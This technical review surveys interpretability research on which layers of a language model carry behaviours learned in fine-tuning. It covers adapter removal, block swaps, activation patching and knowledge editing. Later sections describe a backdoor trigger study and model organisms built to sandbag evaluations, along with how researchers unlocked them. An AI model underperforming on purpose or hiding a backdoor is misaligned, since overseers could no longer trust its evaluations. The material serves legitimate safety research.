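| 18–23 | 1.53–2.97 |
| 24–29 | 1.06–1.45 |
| 30–35 | 0.77–1.07 |

For the oracle that failed on "flag", removing the adapter from layers 18 to 23 raised the probability from 0.25 to about 0.73. The updates in the middle layers therefore contribute a lot to the failure. Each figure comes from only 20 sets of activations, but removing the adapter from either layers 12 to 17 or layers 18 to 23 helped in all five oracles.

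The rest of the table mainly reflects another learned behaviour, the ability to answer such questions at all. This ability disappears without the adapter in layers 0 to 5, and removing the whole adapter also brings the probability close to zero. For the same reason, we couldn't learn anything about the blind spot from a keep test. An oracle with only its middle updates wouldn't report "leaf" or any other secret word.

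Instead of zeroing the layers under test, an experimenter could give them the adapter from the oracle trained on the original model. This could be a better reference state because that oracle can read activations and lacks the blind spot, but two separately trained adapters might not work well together.

Surprisingly, removing the adapters in layers 12 to 17 restores the word, even though, according to the paper, the activations don't enter the oracle until layer 18, so those adapters would run before there is anything to read. Part of the failure may therefore be a general bias against the word, whatever the activations contain. Converting the oracle's internal vectors into word predictions at each layer shows the suppression growing sharply in the late layers. Removing the last six adapters did not reliably reverse it, so the suppression becomes visible in layers that don't cause it.

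Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) report the main exception to the middle-layer pattern in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*. They trained a rank-1 LoRA adapter, the smallest possible, on 1,000 worked solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. On three benchmarks, this adapter recovered 73 to 90% of the improvement from fine-tuning all the weights. On MATH500, for example, the base model scored 83.4%, the adapted model 91.0% and the fully fine-tuned model 92.2%.

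They then removed the adapter from each of the model's 64 layers in turn. Removing it from layers 44, 45, 46 and 62 had the greatest effects, as measured by KL divergence. This measure counts any change in the model's predictions, whether or not it affects the reasoning. For example, one part of the adapter responds to the word "Wait", which reasoning models often write before checking their work. An update that changed only how often the model wrote "Wait" could have a large KL divergence without helping it solve anything. The layers where updates affect the wording most may therefore not be the ones where they improve the answers.

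Ward and colleagues tested models on the benchmarks themselves after removing either all the attention updates or all the MLP updates. The model with only the MLP updates still beat the base model, while the one with only the attention updates performed poorly and fell below the base model on one of the three benchmarks. Perlman and colleagues cite earlier work on ranking models in which attention updates improved performance more. An experiment that varies only the attention updates could therefore find the right layers for one behaviour and miss most of the learning behind another.

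### Swapping blocks between two trained models

The reference state can also be another trained model. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train two 64-layer models to solve programming problems, starting from the same weights. They rewarded one model for passing small tests and the other only for passing every test, including those with large inputs. The first wrote more programs that ran out of time or memory, and the second wrote more that gave wrong answers. The two solved about the same number of hard problems.

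The researchers first joined the two models at a single cut, taking the layers before the cut from one model and the rest from the other. They tried cuts at layers 16, 24, 32 and 48, with each model in turn supplying the earlier layers. Replacing only the first 16 layers or only the last 16 changed the number of programs that ran out of time by fewer than six. The change in behaviour came almost entirely from the layers in between.

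They then swapped two blocks of layers separately. Layers 24 to 31, an eighth of the model, accounted for about half of the difference in timeouts. Layers 16 to 47 reproduced all of it or slightly more. The stitched models solved between 32.8% and 37.4% of the problems, so the swaps changed how the programs failed without making the model worse overall.

The block swaps were made in both directions, so they serve as both isolation and ablation tests. Inserting the loose model's layers 16 to 47 into the strict model isolates what those layers learned from the loose reward, and makes the strict model behave like the loose one. The reverse swap ablates the same updates and makes the loose model behave like the strict one. The middle half of the layers is therefore both necessary and sufficient for the difference. If layers 24 to 31 account for about half of that difference in each direction,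 their isolation gain and ablation loss are about equal, so there is little sign of net overlap between them and the other layers.

The result covers only what differs between the two models. Anything that both learned from reinforcement learning is present in every stitched version, so it can't show up in the comparison. The block is also half the network, and the evidence comes from one pair of models.

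The size of the weight changes would not have shown this pattern, because the changes were spread almost evenly across the layers. Each layer contributed close to 1/64 of the total squared difference between the two models' weights, except layers 0 and 1, which contributed less. Layers 24 to 36 were only slightly above average. The changes in the outer quarters were about as large as those in the middle but had almost no effect on the behaviour.

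Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, also swapped blocks, but between base models and versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. They report that fine-tuned blocks from the middle of the network can slightly improve a base model, while blocks from either end make it worse. For the 13-billion-parameter version of the open model OLMo 2, the effects on MMLU, the set of exam questions, were these:

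| Fine-tuned block placed in the base model | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| First 20% of layers | −0.001 |
| Middle layers | +0.003 |
| Last 20% of layers | −0.002 |

These differences are too small to show which layers carry the behaviour. Even if the researchers used all of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions, an accuracy near 60% would have a standard error of about 0.004. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the changes are marginal but argue that the trend is consistent across models and datasets.

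The main problem is that MMLU tests knowledge the base model already had, and a larger sample wouldn't solve that. A swap can only locate a behaviour if the two complete models differ in it. Instruction-following would have been the natural choice, but Zhao and colleagues ran their swap tests on six other datasets and used IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark, elsewhere in the study.

They did find clear differences in the weights. When they fine-tuned OLMo 2 13B themselves, the attention weights changed about twice as much in the last layer as in the early ones. In their interpretation, new learning overwrites old features in the late layers and combines with them in the middle layers. Some of their evidence comes from training adapters in only some layers, which doesn't test the original updates because the chosen layers can learn differently when trained this way. Zheng and colleagues'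 result is a reason to be cautious about inferring a layer's role from how much it changed.

### Attention patterns in two stages of Tulu

In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) compared successive stages of the same model's training to study how it responds when a prompt contains a cue towards a wrong answer, such as "I think the answer is B". Models often give up a correct answer after such a cue, which the researchers call caving. In the open model Tulu 3 8B, cues had a stronger effect after the final reinforcement learning stage than before it. On one set of questions, the amount by which a cue raised the probability of the wrong option grew by 0.075.

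To find the layers responsible, the researchers swapped attention patterns between the checkpoints saved before and after this stage. An attention pattern specifies how much each position in the text draws on every earlier one. They ran both checkpoints on the same prompt, recorded one checkpoint's patterns in the chosen layers, and substituted them for the other checkpoint's patterns. The receiving checkpoint computed everything else with its own weights.

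They reported the fraction of the difference between the two checkpoints that the swap removed, so a value of 1 means the receiving checkpoint matched the other one. They chose layers 10 to 15 because these lie just below the first heads that attend strongly to the letter in the cue. They later also tested layer 17, which contains an important "writer" head. Resetting a writer head's output to what it would be without the cue often restores the right answer.

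| Layers with swapped patterns | Later patterns into the earlier checkpoint | Earlier patterns into the later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| 17 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 10–15 and 17 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Overlap (separate effects minus joint effect) | 0.48 | 0.52 |

The separate effects of layers 10 to 15 and of layer 17 add up to 1.37 and 1.40, more than the whole difference between the checkpoints, so the two sets of layers must share part of their effect. The shared part is about half of that difference. Layers 10 to 15 add 0.20 to 0.25 to the effect of layer 17, and layer 17 adds 0.16 to the effect of layers 10 to 15.

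The right-hand column is evidence that layer 17 and layers 10 to 15 do not hold redundant copies of the learned behaviour. Layer 17 alone is worth 0.64 of the difference, so if it had its own copy, at least that much would remain after resetting layers 10 to 15 in the later checkpoint. Only 0.28 remained. If layers 10 to 15 had their own copy, resetting layer 17 would have left at least 0.73, but only 0.32 remained.

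The figures fit better with a chain in which layers 10 to 15 change the information in the residual stream and layer 17 computes its attention pattern from that information. Swapping the earlier patterns changes layer 17's pattern too, and a pattern copied from the donor's layer 17 already reflects what the donor's earlier layers did. The two swaps therefore transfer much of the same signal. The experimenter could check this by swapping the patterns in layers 10 to 15 while holding layer 17's pattern fixed. If the chain explains the overlap, the effect should drop from about 0.7 to roughly 0.2.

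The estimates are less precise than two decimal places suggest, because they come from 57 questions and a small difference between the checkpoints. The researchers also measured the role of layer 17 on the same questions where they first noticed it. However, they tested 20 random sets of six layers that avoided the suspected ones, and each set shifted the result by less than 0.3 of the difference between the checkpoints, in either direction.

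The swap also worked in OLMo 2 7B, where layers 12 to 17 moved 0.61 and 0.62 of the difference. At the next step in the route, swapping the three layers that contain the heads that attend to the cue's letter moved OLMo about halfway towards the other checkpoint, but moved Tulu in the wrong direction by a little under 0.3.

### Where the mechanism runs and where the learning happened

A pattern swap shows which layers have a difference in attention that matters, but not which weights produced that difference. This is because the donor's attention patterns in layers 10 to 15 also depend on the output of its earlier layers. The weight changes from training that produced the difference could be in those six layers, in earlier ones, or in both.

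Gupta and colleagues also copied weights but got a quite different result. They studied caving in chat format, where special markers separate the user's messages from the assistant's. The base model, Llama 3.1 8B, followed cues readily in plain text but hardly functioned in chat format, where it answered only 3% of the test questions correctly without a cue. After supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, it answered 74% correctly without a cue and, when there was a cue, gave the wrong answer it suggested on 80% of the prompts.

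| Fine-tuned weights copied into the base model | Correct without a cue | Follows the wrong cue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 21% |
| MLPs of layers 0 and 1 | 22% | 57% |
| Layers 0–11 | 72% | 90% |
| All (the fine-tuned model) | 74% | 80% |

The first 12 of 32 layers are sufficient for this learned behaviour by the definition of an isolation test, and two early MLPs supply a large part of it. But the heads that carry a cue's influence to the answer are in layers 15 to 20, and they already existed in the base model. When the researchers replaced the query and output weights of six of these heads with the base model's, the fine-tuned model still followed cues 81 to 82% of the time, compared with 80% before.

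The most likely explanation is that fine-tuning taught the early layers to handle chat format, which let the existing heads do in chat what they already did in plain text. If so, the learned change and the mechanism behind the behaviour are in different layers. An experimenter would look in the early layers to undo the training and in the middle layers to block the effect of cues.

Learning to rank documents may likewise depend on MLP updates in the first few layers, perhaps to process the format of a query followed by a document. The RankLLaMA tests could not have detected such a dependence, because Perlman and colleagues left all the MLP updates on.

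### Do the middle layers carry most learned behaviours?

The next table gives the results by relative depth, where 0% is the start of the first layer and 100% is the end of the last. It leaves out Zhao and colleagues' swaps because their effects were too small to rank the blocks.

| Study | What the training changed | Type of evidence | Most important layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
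| Perlman and colleagues | Ranking of documents | Keep and omit, attention only | 10–18 of 32 | 28–56% |
| Soligo and colleagues | Broad misalignment | Probably keep | 12–35 of 48 | 25–75% |
| Bersia and Gaintseva | Failure to report one word | Omit | 12–23 of 36 | 33–67% |
| Ward and colleagues | Written reasoning | Omit, scored by KL divergence | 44–46 and 62 of 64 | 69–73% and 97–98% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Slow or efficient programs | Swaps in both directions | 16–47 of 64 | 25–75% |
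| Gupta and colleagues | Strength of cues in Tulu | Attention-pattern swaps | 10–15 and 17 of 32 | 31–50% and 53–56% |
| Gupta and colleagues | Caving in chat format | Keep | 0–11 of 32 | 0–38% |

The middle layers rank highest for five of the seven behaviours, and all five ranges include the layers from 38% to 50% of the model's depth. This is a real pattern, given how different the behaviours and training methods are, but it is weaker evidence than five independent searches with the same result would be. Soligo and colleagues' remark compares the middle half only with the two ends, and Gupta and colleagues chose their six layers because of where certain heads were. Only Perlman and colleagues, and Bersia and Gaintseva, tested blocks of equal size across the whole model.

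The rule fails for behaviours that require the model to handle a new kind of input or output. The early layers were sufficient for caving in chat format, and the activation oracles could not answer at all without their early updates. The middle layers look most important when both models being compared can already do the task but do it differently, as with Zheng and colleagues' programs and Tulu's response to cues. Ward and colleagues' adapter may be an exception because its important layers are deeper, but a test scored on correct answers could identify different layers as important.

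"Middle" is also too broad to guide an experiment by itself. If a 32-layer model is split into equal thirds, the boundary between early and middle falls at about layer 11. That is inside the important region of both RankLLaMA and Tulu, so testing by thirds would split each region between two groups and could make either region look less important than it is.

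## Does training only one block show where a behaviour normally sits?

Training only one block shows that the block can learn to produce the behaviour, but not that it does so when the whole model is trained. In full training, other blocks may produce most of the behaviour, or the same block may produce it in another way. An isolation test trains the whole model and then keeps only one block's updates. Researchers call success in either test sufficiency, and the two results are easy to confuse because only one block's updates are active in each test.

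Suppose that training all the layers gives the middle group M a set of updates. Isolation keeps those updates, resets the other groups and gives the score v(M). The alternative is to start again from the base model, freeze every layer outside M and train M alone. Call the resulting score t(M). The updates that M received in the full training run are among those that this second run could find, so a perfect search would give

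t(M) ≥ v(M)

A low t(M) is therefore evidence that M's existing updates are not enough by themselves, but a high t(M) is little evidence either way. In the invented three-group model, keeping the early layers' updates gave a score of only 3%. Training the early layers alone might still reach 80%, because they would have to learn what the middle and deep layers otherwise supply.

The inequality can fail in practice because training may settle on a poor solution or optimise something other than the reported score.

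### One vector at almost any layer

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, froze the model's own weights and trained only steering vectors, which are fixed vectors added to the residual stream after a layer. They used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to maths problems. In one condition they trained vectors at every layer together, and in each of the others they trained a vector at only one layer. The table gives average accuracy on six maths benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has 28 layers.

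| What was trained | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.3% |
| Vector at layer 0 | 35.1% |
| Vector at layer 16 (the best single layer) | 40.1% |
| Vector at layer 24 | 21.1% |
| Vector at layer 27 (the last) | 29.4% |
| Vectors at all layers | 42.9% |
| All the model's weights | 43.8% |

No single layer trained alone matched the gain from training all the vectors together, but layer 16 recovered 90% of that gain and layer 0 recovered 73%. The 28 separate gains add up to about 21 times the joint gain. These figures therefore can't show what each layer does in the jointly trained model, unless joint training puts a nearly complete copy of the improvement into almost every layer, which seems unlikely.

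The gap between training one layer's vector and training all of them also depends on how the model generates text. The scores above come from sampling each token at random according to its probability. Under greedy decoding, where the model always takes the most probable token, several single-layer vectors matched the full set. Sinii and colleagues suggest that training one vector can find the right mechanism but can't concentrate the model's predictions enough. Greedy decoding alone raised the untrained model's score from 14.3% to 24.8%, more than a third of the gain from training all the vectors.

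A low score may reflect the training method rather than the layer. Vectors at layers 23 and 24 reached only about 21%, while those at layers 22 and 25 reached 35.5% and 38.2%. The researchers traced the problem to the normalisation at the input of layer 25, which the two low-scoring vectors had to pass through.

Vectors trained at different layers can also reach similar scores in different ways. The last layer's vector mainly made the model begin its answer with the word "To". Adding "To" to the prompt improved the untrained model by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of that vector's gain. The vector one layer earlier worked largely through the final MLP and also made words such as "calculations" more likely. To test whether early vectors turn into later ones as they pass through the network, the researchers compared the changes these vectors caused at each later layer with the vector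 trained there. The changes were nearly perpendicular to the trained vectors.

Sinii and colleagues trained one layer at a time because layers interact during joint training, which makes it hard to attribute the result to any one of them. Training layers separately cleanly measures what each can do, but it removes interactions that are part of how the jointly trained model works, so it doesn't measure what each layer contributes to that model. An isolation test of the jointly trained model would keep one of its trained vectors at a time and remove the others.

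For the broad misalignment that Soligo and colleagues studied, training single layers and removing adapters give roughly the same answer. They found that single-layer adapters worked best in layers 20 to 28 of 48. Adapters in layers 29 to 31 sometimes learned only the narrow behaviour, and learned it poorly, and rank-1 adapters in later layers did not work. This fits their finding that most of the misalignment remained after they removed the first and last 12 adapters. The late layers could still contribute in the fully trained model by strengthening a signal that the middle layers write.

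### The best layer may only be a good place to push

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) studies models that draw conclusions from facts scattered through their fine-tuning data. In one task, the training examples gave distances and directions between "City 12345" and other cities, and the model then had to identify City 12345. In another, the model saw inputs and outputs of an unnamed function and later had to describe it. In a third, the model learned to make consistently risky or safe choices and then answered questions about its attitude to risk.

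The researchers trained LoRA adapters on the MLPs of Gemma 3 12B, either in all layers or in only one. The best single layer was 22 for risk, 2 for the function 3x + 2, and 15 for recognising Tokyo. On risk, the best single-layer adapters did as well as the all-layer adapter. On functions and cities, the all-layer adapter almost completely failed the test, probably because it overfitted the training examples. The all-layer model therefore had no behaviour to locate on those two tasks, and the results for layers 2 and 15 apply only to the models trained at those layers.

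These results also show how the inequality can fail. The all-layer adapter could change more of the model but scored worse, because it was trained for accurate distances and function values, while the test measured something else.

The single-layer adapters had learned something very simple. The researchers recorded the vector that an adapter added at 40 token positions, 20 in a training example and 20 in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all of them lay along the same line. A single fixed vector extracted from the adapter also produced the behaviour, but less reliably.

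The researchers hypothesise that the base model already represents concepts such as risk, and that training finds a vector that pushes the activations towards the right one. If so, the best layer for an adapter is one where the push can reach the model's existing mechanisms, which may be in later layers. Even at one layer, the solution isn't unique. When the researchers trained vectors directly for the function task, different random seeds produced vectors pointing in quite different directions.

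A backdoor task gives the clearest hint of such a split. The model had to choose risky options only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Adding a vector at the last token, with or without the trigger present, was enough to produce this conditional behaviour on examples like those in training. The trigger stopped working when the researchers restored the base model's attention queries at that token in all layers, so the vector seems to have made existing attention heads attend to the trigger. This evidence is preliminary, and neither the vector nor the adapter let the model report that it had a backdoor.

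### Random heads can learn truthfulness

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested whether a component's ability to learn a behaviour on its own shows that the behaviour belongs there. They used Alpaca 7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads, and questions that people often answer with misconceptions.

The study began with an existing method that trains a simple classifier on each head's output to tell true answers from false ones. The method selects the 16 heads with the most accurate classifiers and adds to each a vector calculated from the same outputs. Adding the vectors made the model's answers more truthful, and it worked much better at the selected heads than at 16 random ones, which looks like strong evidence that the selected heads are special.

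Wang and Veitch then trained the edits instead of calculating them, using a form of LoRA restricted to the chosen heads. Edits to the 16 selected heads worked about as well as training across all the heads, but in many cases edits to 16 random heads did too. The selected heads had stood out earlier partly because the calculated vectors were poor, and because the selection and the vectors used the same activations.

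They also trained 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Five of them matched the result of training all the heads, and none of the five had an accurate classifier. If this small sample is typical, around 200 of the model's 1,024 heads could each make it truthful. Success with a single head was therefore not evidence of where truthfulness sits. The selected heads did keep a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, so they may be special in some other respect.

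### Dropping adapters or never training them

In *Not All LoRA Parameters Are Essential*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with adapters in all 32 layers and then dropped the adapters above a chosen boundary. For comparison, they separately trained adapters in only the bottom 20 layers.

| Adapters | Questions on several documents (exact match) | Maths problems (exact match) | Summaries (rated by a language model) | Translation (BLEU) |
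|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and kept in all layers | 73.1 | 73.1 | 79.5 | 33.0 |
| Trained in all layers, upper ones dropped | 74.1 | 74.3 | 80.6 | 35.8 |
| Trained only in the bottom 20 layers | 73.0 | 73.9 | 79.8 | 33.3 |

The two approaches broadly agree here. The lower layers can learn enough when trained alone, and what they learn when trained with the upper layers is also enough by itself. The upper adapters are unnecessary for these scores, but the researchers didn't test them alone.

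Dropping adapters after training gave slightly better scores than never training them, most clearly in translation. The researchers take this as a reason to train all the layers first. But they chose the boundary for each dataset by testing different cuts on validation examples, while the other method always used 20 layers. Part of the advantage could come from this tuning. The maths differences are too small to interpret, since a score near 74% on 1,319 problems has a standard error of about 1.2 points.

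The comparison also lacks a score for the model before fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how much of the learned improvement either method preserved.

### Where a fault appears and where training repairs it

A behaviour's location may also be a poor guide to where new training works best. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, studied MedGemma 4B, which sometimes changes its yes-or-no answer about a chest X-ray when a user rewords the question. At layer 17, they found a feature (a pattern of activity) that responded to how a question was phrased. In one example, undoing the rewording's effect on this feature reversed 28% of the shift between the two answers, compared with an average of 8% for control features.

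They therefore trained adapters in layers 15 to 19 to make the answers consistent and accurate. They later tried two other layer ranges and measured how much rewording changed the difference between the "yes" and "no" scores.

| Layers trained | Number of layers | Adapter parameters | Reduction in the effect of wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 11 | 4.8 million | 86% |
| 15–19 | 5 | 4.4 million | 80% |
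| 25–33 | 9 | 7.9 million | 63% |

The early layers did best, and the researchers suggest that this is because early changes stop the sensitivity from developing. But the early range did only slightly better than the middle one, with more than twice as many layers. The parameter counts also imply that each early layer had about half as many adapter parameters as each layer in the other ranges, so either the designs differed or one of the counts is wrong. A fair comparison would use ranges of equal size with identical adapters.

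More tellingly, training any one of the three ranges eliminated every changed answer on the 355 validation examples. Even layers 25 to 33, which run well after the feature at layer 17, learned to repair the fault. That repair isn't evidence against the feature, which may still help to cause the fault, although the causal evidence comes from one example.

### Finding a fact and editing it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) had already found this kind of mismatch in factual knowledge. They used causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject of a prompt, then restores the original activations at a few layers to see whether the right answer returns. They compared the results with those from ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by changing one MLP matrix. If tracing shows where a model stores a fact, edits should work best at those layers.

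In a test of 652 facts in GPT-J, a 28-layer model, the choice of layer to edit accounted for 94.7% of the variation in editing success. Adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to rewrite, with a correlation of −0.13.

This is partly a ceiling effect. The average edit achieved at least 96% of the possible change at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But the result also held for other editing methods and goals, including erasing facts, where the choice of layer accounted for much less of the variation. Tracing explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation, when the edit had to work on the same noisy prompts that tracing uses.

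Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact but only some happen to. An edit at one layer can then override what others contribute. On this view, the tracing results may correctly show where the model carries information without showing where a change is most effective. Their tests covered short factual prompts and two fairly small models, so other kinds of knowledge might behave differently.

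*KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) suggests that tracing may be too unstable to identify a single layer. For the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, tracing pointed to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. These are only a few examples, but a measurement that varies this much would predict editing success poorly even if success depended on the fact's true location.

The match between tracing and editing is better over broader regions. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that fill in masked words in any order instead of writing from left to right. Tracing and editing both identified the early-to-middle MLPs, but the best layers didn't exactly coincide, so they chose where to edit by testing the edits. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that layers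 chosen by tracing did better than the last three layers on four of five measures, with the largest improvement, from 70.9 to 75.0, on a measure of generalisation. The last layers are a weak comparison, however, because editing worked worst there in GPT-J.

The strongest evidence that location can matter comes from *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026), in which the researchers chose which weights training would change. They taught OLMo models personal details about invented people, such as phone numbers and email addresses. They divided the people into six groups, and training on each group's details could change only that group's own random 5% of the eligible weights, which were spread over all but the last two layers.

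Existing methods for making a model forget mostly changed the wrong weights. They seemed successful when judged by the model's answers, but attacks could recover the information. When given the correct weights, even a simple method erased the details and resisted those attacks. Hase and colleagues had measured what models answered after an edit, which is a less demanding test than checking whether the original information can be recovered. Locating the weights precisely may therefore matter more for removing knowledge than for overriding it.

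*LACUNA* also illustrates that a part of a model being able to learn something is weak evidence that the model would normally store it there. The chosen weights had no special connection with phone numbers, but they learned many of them because the other weights weren't allowed to.

### Using an old localisation to guide new training

Some methods locate the components behind a task, freeze the rest and continue training. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen and colleagues tested whether locating the components first helps. They trained Mistral 7B on five tasks, including arithmetic and judging sentence sentiment, while trying to preserve its performance on science questions. They compared training all the components, 800 located beforehand, and 800 random ones with the same mix of attention and MLP parts.

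Training the located components worked better than training everything, but hardly better than training the random ones. Restricting the training seemed to help regardless of which components were trained. For arithmetic, the located set had an advantage only when it contained 3,000 or more components. That was nearly 80% of the model's total, so the method was close to ordinary fine-tuning.

The initial localisation was somewhat more useful for knowledge. In tests of forgetting, where higher scores mean more complete forgetting, the results were as follows:

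| Components trained | Biology knowledge | Continuing repeated patterns |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.685 | 0.873 |
| Random | 0.716 | 0.952 |
| Located beforehand | 0.736 | 0.955 |

The researchers think this is because skills such as continuing patterns depend more on attention, whose role shifts considerably during training, while factual knowledge depends more on MLPs, which change less. An old localisation therefore goes out of date faster for skills. But the advantage for biology is just 0.020, which supports only a modest difference between the tasks.

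Restricting the training also changed how the model came to do the task. The researchers added up how much the effect of each connection between components changed during training. In the pattern task, the total for attention was 1.25 when all components could learn and 1.56 when only the located ones could. Freezing the other components moved the mechanism further from its original form, so the restricted run was a poor guide to what unrestricted training does.

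In a preliminary test on arithmetic, they first fine-tuned the whole model, located the important components in the result, and then used that localisation to choose which components to train. This clearly improved results on both arithmetic and the science questions compared with the earlier localisation. Components that are important for a task after full training thus seem to be good ones to train alone. It is much less safe to infer that a component is normally important for a task because it can learn the task when trained alone, since random components could also learn these tasks.

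## Does restoring a signal at one layer show that the layer is sufficient?

Restoring a signal at one layer can show that the state there carries enough information for the later layers to produce the behaviour. It doesn't show that the layer computed that information, because the restored state includes what all the earlier layers computed. An isolation test, which switches those earlier layers off, may give the opposite result for the same layer.

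### What a patch copies

Most restoration experiments use activation patching. The experimenter saves the model's activations on a clean prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", and copies one of them into a run on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Louvre is in". The later layers run as usual, and the output may move from "Paris" towards "Rome". Recovery is the fraction of the gap between the two runs' outputs that the patch closes. Researchers usually repeat the test for many layers, token positions or components.

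The recovery depends on how much of the residual stream the experimenter copies. Each layer receives its input only through the stream, so the final output depends only on the stream at layer l:

output = G(h(l))

Here h(l) stands for the vectors at all token positions, and G for everything the model does from layer l onwards. Copying the whole of h(l) from the clean run therefore reproduces the clean output exactly at every layer, whatever that layer does, so this test can't locate the behaviour in particular layers.

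Useful patches copy only part of the state. If the experimenter copies only the vector at the last position, recovery is usually low in early layers and high in late ones, and the depth at which it rises shows the layer by which the information has reached that position. Copying only what one layer adds to the residual stream is more specific, but the layer still computed that addition from clean input.

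### A cross-section of the computation

Suppose a circuit has two chains. A feeds B, which feeds C, while D feeds E, which feeds F. The output is C + F. Each component outputs 1 on the clean run and 0 on the corrupted run, and B, C, E and F pass on what they receive unchanged.

| Experiment | Output |
|---|---|
| Clean run | 2 |
| Corrupted run | 0 |
| Corrupted run, restore B | 1 |
| Corrupted run, restore A and B | 1 |
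| Corrupted run, restore B and E | 2 |
| Clean run, switch off A and D | 0 |

Restoring B and E is enough because C and F then receive the right values. The pair forms a cross-section of the circuit, since every route to the output passes through one of them. Restoring any one component from each chain would also work, so nine pairs pass this test, although the computation uses all six components.

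In the last row, A and D are off, so B and E still run but have nothing to pass on. Inserting saved values at B and E is sufficient for the behaviour, but they cannot produce those values without A and D. Likewise, copying the middle layers' output from a clean run tests what they produce with input from the early layers, whereas isolating the middle layers tests what they can do without that input.

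Heimersheim and Nanda give a toy example with the phrase "Nobel Peace Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and predicts "Prize". If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, restoring the neuron's output alone brings "Prize" back. Restoring the head's output alone doesn't, because the neuron acts as an AND gate that also requires the word "Peace", which is missing from the corrupted prompt.

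### When can a single intervention work?

In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) explain why restoring a signal works at some depths and fails at others. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test, and a model organism is a model that researchers have given an unwanted behaviour in order to study it. Their organisms, built from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, answered science questions well in an honest condition and badly in a sandbagging one.

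They installed the behaviour in four ways. The first was an instruction in the prompt. The second was fine-tuning the model to answer correctly only when it saw a password. The third was reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers when the prompt mentioned an evaluation. The fourth, circuit breaking, started from a password-locked model and retrained it so that its middle-layer activations were far from their usual values whenever the password was missing.

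For each layer, the researchers averaged the residual vectors at the last token in the honest condition and in the sandbagging condition. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction v, the sandbagging axis. Any residual vector then splits into two parts:

h = s·v + h⊥

The number s measures the position along the axis. The complement, h⊥, is everything else in the vector, including the answer once the model has chosen one. The intervention, which they call a reference graft, replaces s with its average honest value t and leaves the complement alone:

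h → h + (t − s)·v

In their causal model, early layers detect the condition and write a sandbagging value onto the axis. A later layer reads the axis together with the complement and commits to an answer, which it writes into the complement. A single graft at layer l should therefore restore the honest answers when

last write ≤ l ≤ first commit

A graft before the last write fails because a later layer can write the sandbagging value again. After the first commit, a graft is too late because the wrong answer is already in the complement, which the graft doesn't change. Sometimes no layer is suitable for the graft, because the model commits to part of its answer before the last write. A single layer may also both write the value and commit to the answer, which leaves no point between the two at which to intervene.

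For the first three kinds of organism, one graft recovered at least 70% of the lost accuracy in 28 of 33 runs, and the median recovery across all 33 was 96%. In the circuit-broken models, grafting failed at every layer. This fits the account, because circuit breaking had trained each middle layer to change the axis and the complement together.

These successes are poor evidence about where in the model sandbagging originates. Across the 28 successful runs, the median number of layers that would each have been enough alone was 6.5. In one Llama run, a graft worked at any layer from 12 to 30. An experimenter can change the behaviour at any of these layers, as with the steering vectors that worked at almost any layer, but the 19 layers are not separate sources of it. The graft also doesn't supply any knowledge of science, which the rest of the model still has to provide.

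### How well do the measured edges fit?

The evidence for the two edges of the window is uneven. Tan and colleagues estimated the last write from the layer with the strongest write, and the first commit from the layer where the similarity between complements rose most sharply for runs with the same answer relative to other runs. The layer with the strongest write correlated well with the best layer for a graft (0.84), which supports the claim that a graft has to come late enough.

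The commit estimates fit the results less well. In five runs, the strongest write came after the estimated commit, so the window should have been empty, yet a single graft recovered 85 to 100% of the lost accuracy. In all five failed runs, the strongest write came at or before the estimated commit, so at least one layer should have worked. Writing can continue past its peak, as it did in one of the failures, which might explain why those grafts didn't last but would make the five unexpected successes harder to explain. The rule plausibly describes what a single intervention needs, but these estimates of the window's edges can't predict which runs will succeed.

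Restoring more layers didn't always help either. Grafting the whole tested range at once recovered less than the best single layer in 11 of the 33 runs. In two of the Qwen runs, recovery fell from about 100% to 44% in one and 57% in the other.

Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, found a similar window in Qwen3.6-27B, which has 64 layers. Each prompt contained a passage and a table that assigned symbols to several languages. The model had to identify the passage's language and answer with the matching symbol. Mazaheri copied activations at the final position from a donor prompt, which had a passage in another language and a differently arranged table.

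This design can distinguish a copied answer from a copied intermediate result. If the patch carries the donor's language, the model should look that language up in its own prompt's table and produce a symbol that doesn't appear in the donor prompt. Patches up to layer 33 had no detectable effect on the answers, and the predicted symbol began to appear with patches at layer 36. Mazaheri's preferred explanation for the earlier failures is that the model works out the original language again after the patch. Patches in much deeper layers increasingly destroyed the calculation instead of changing its input.

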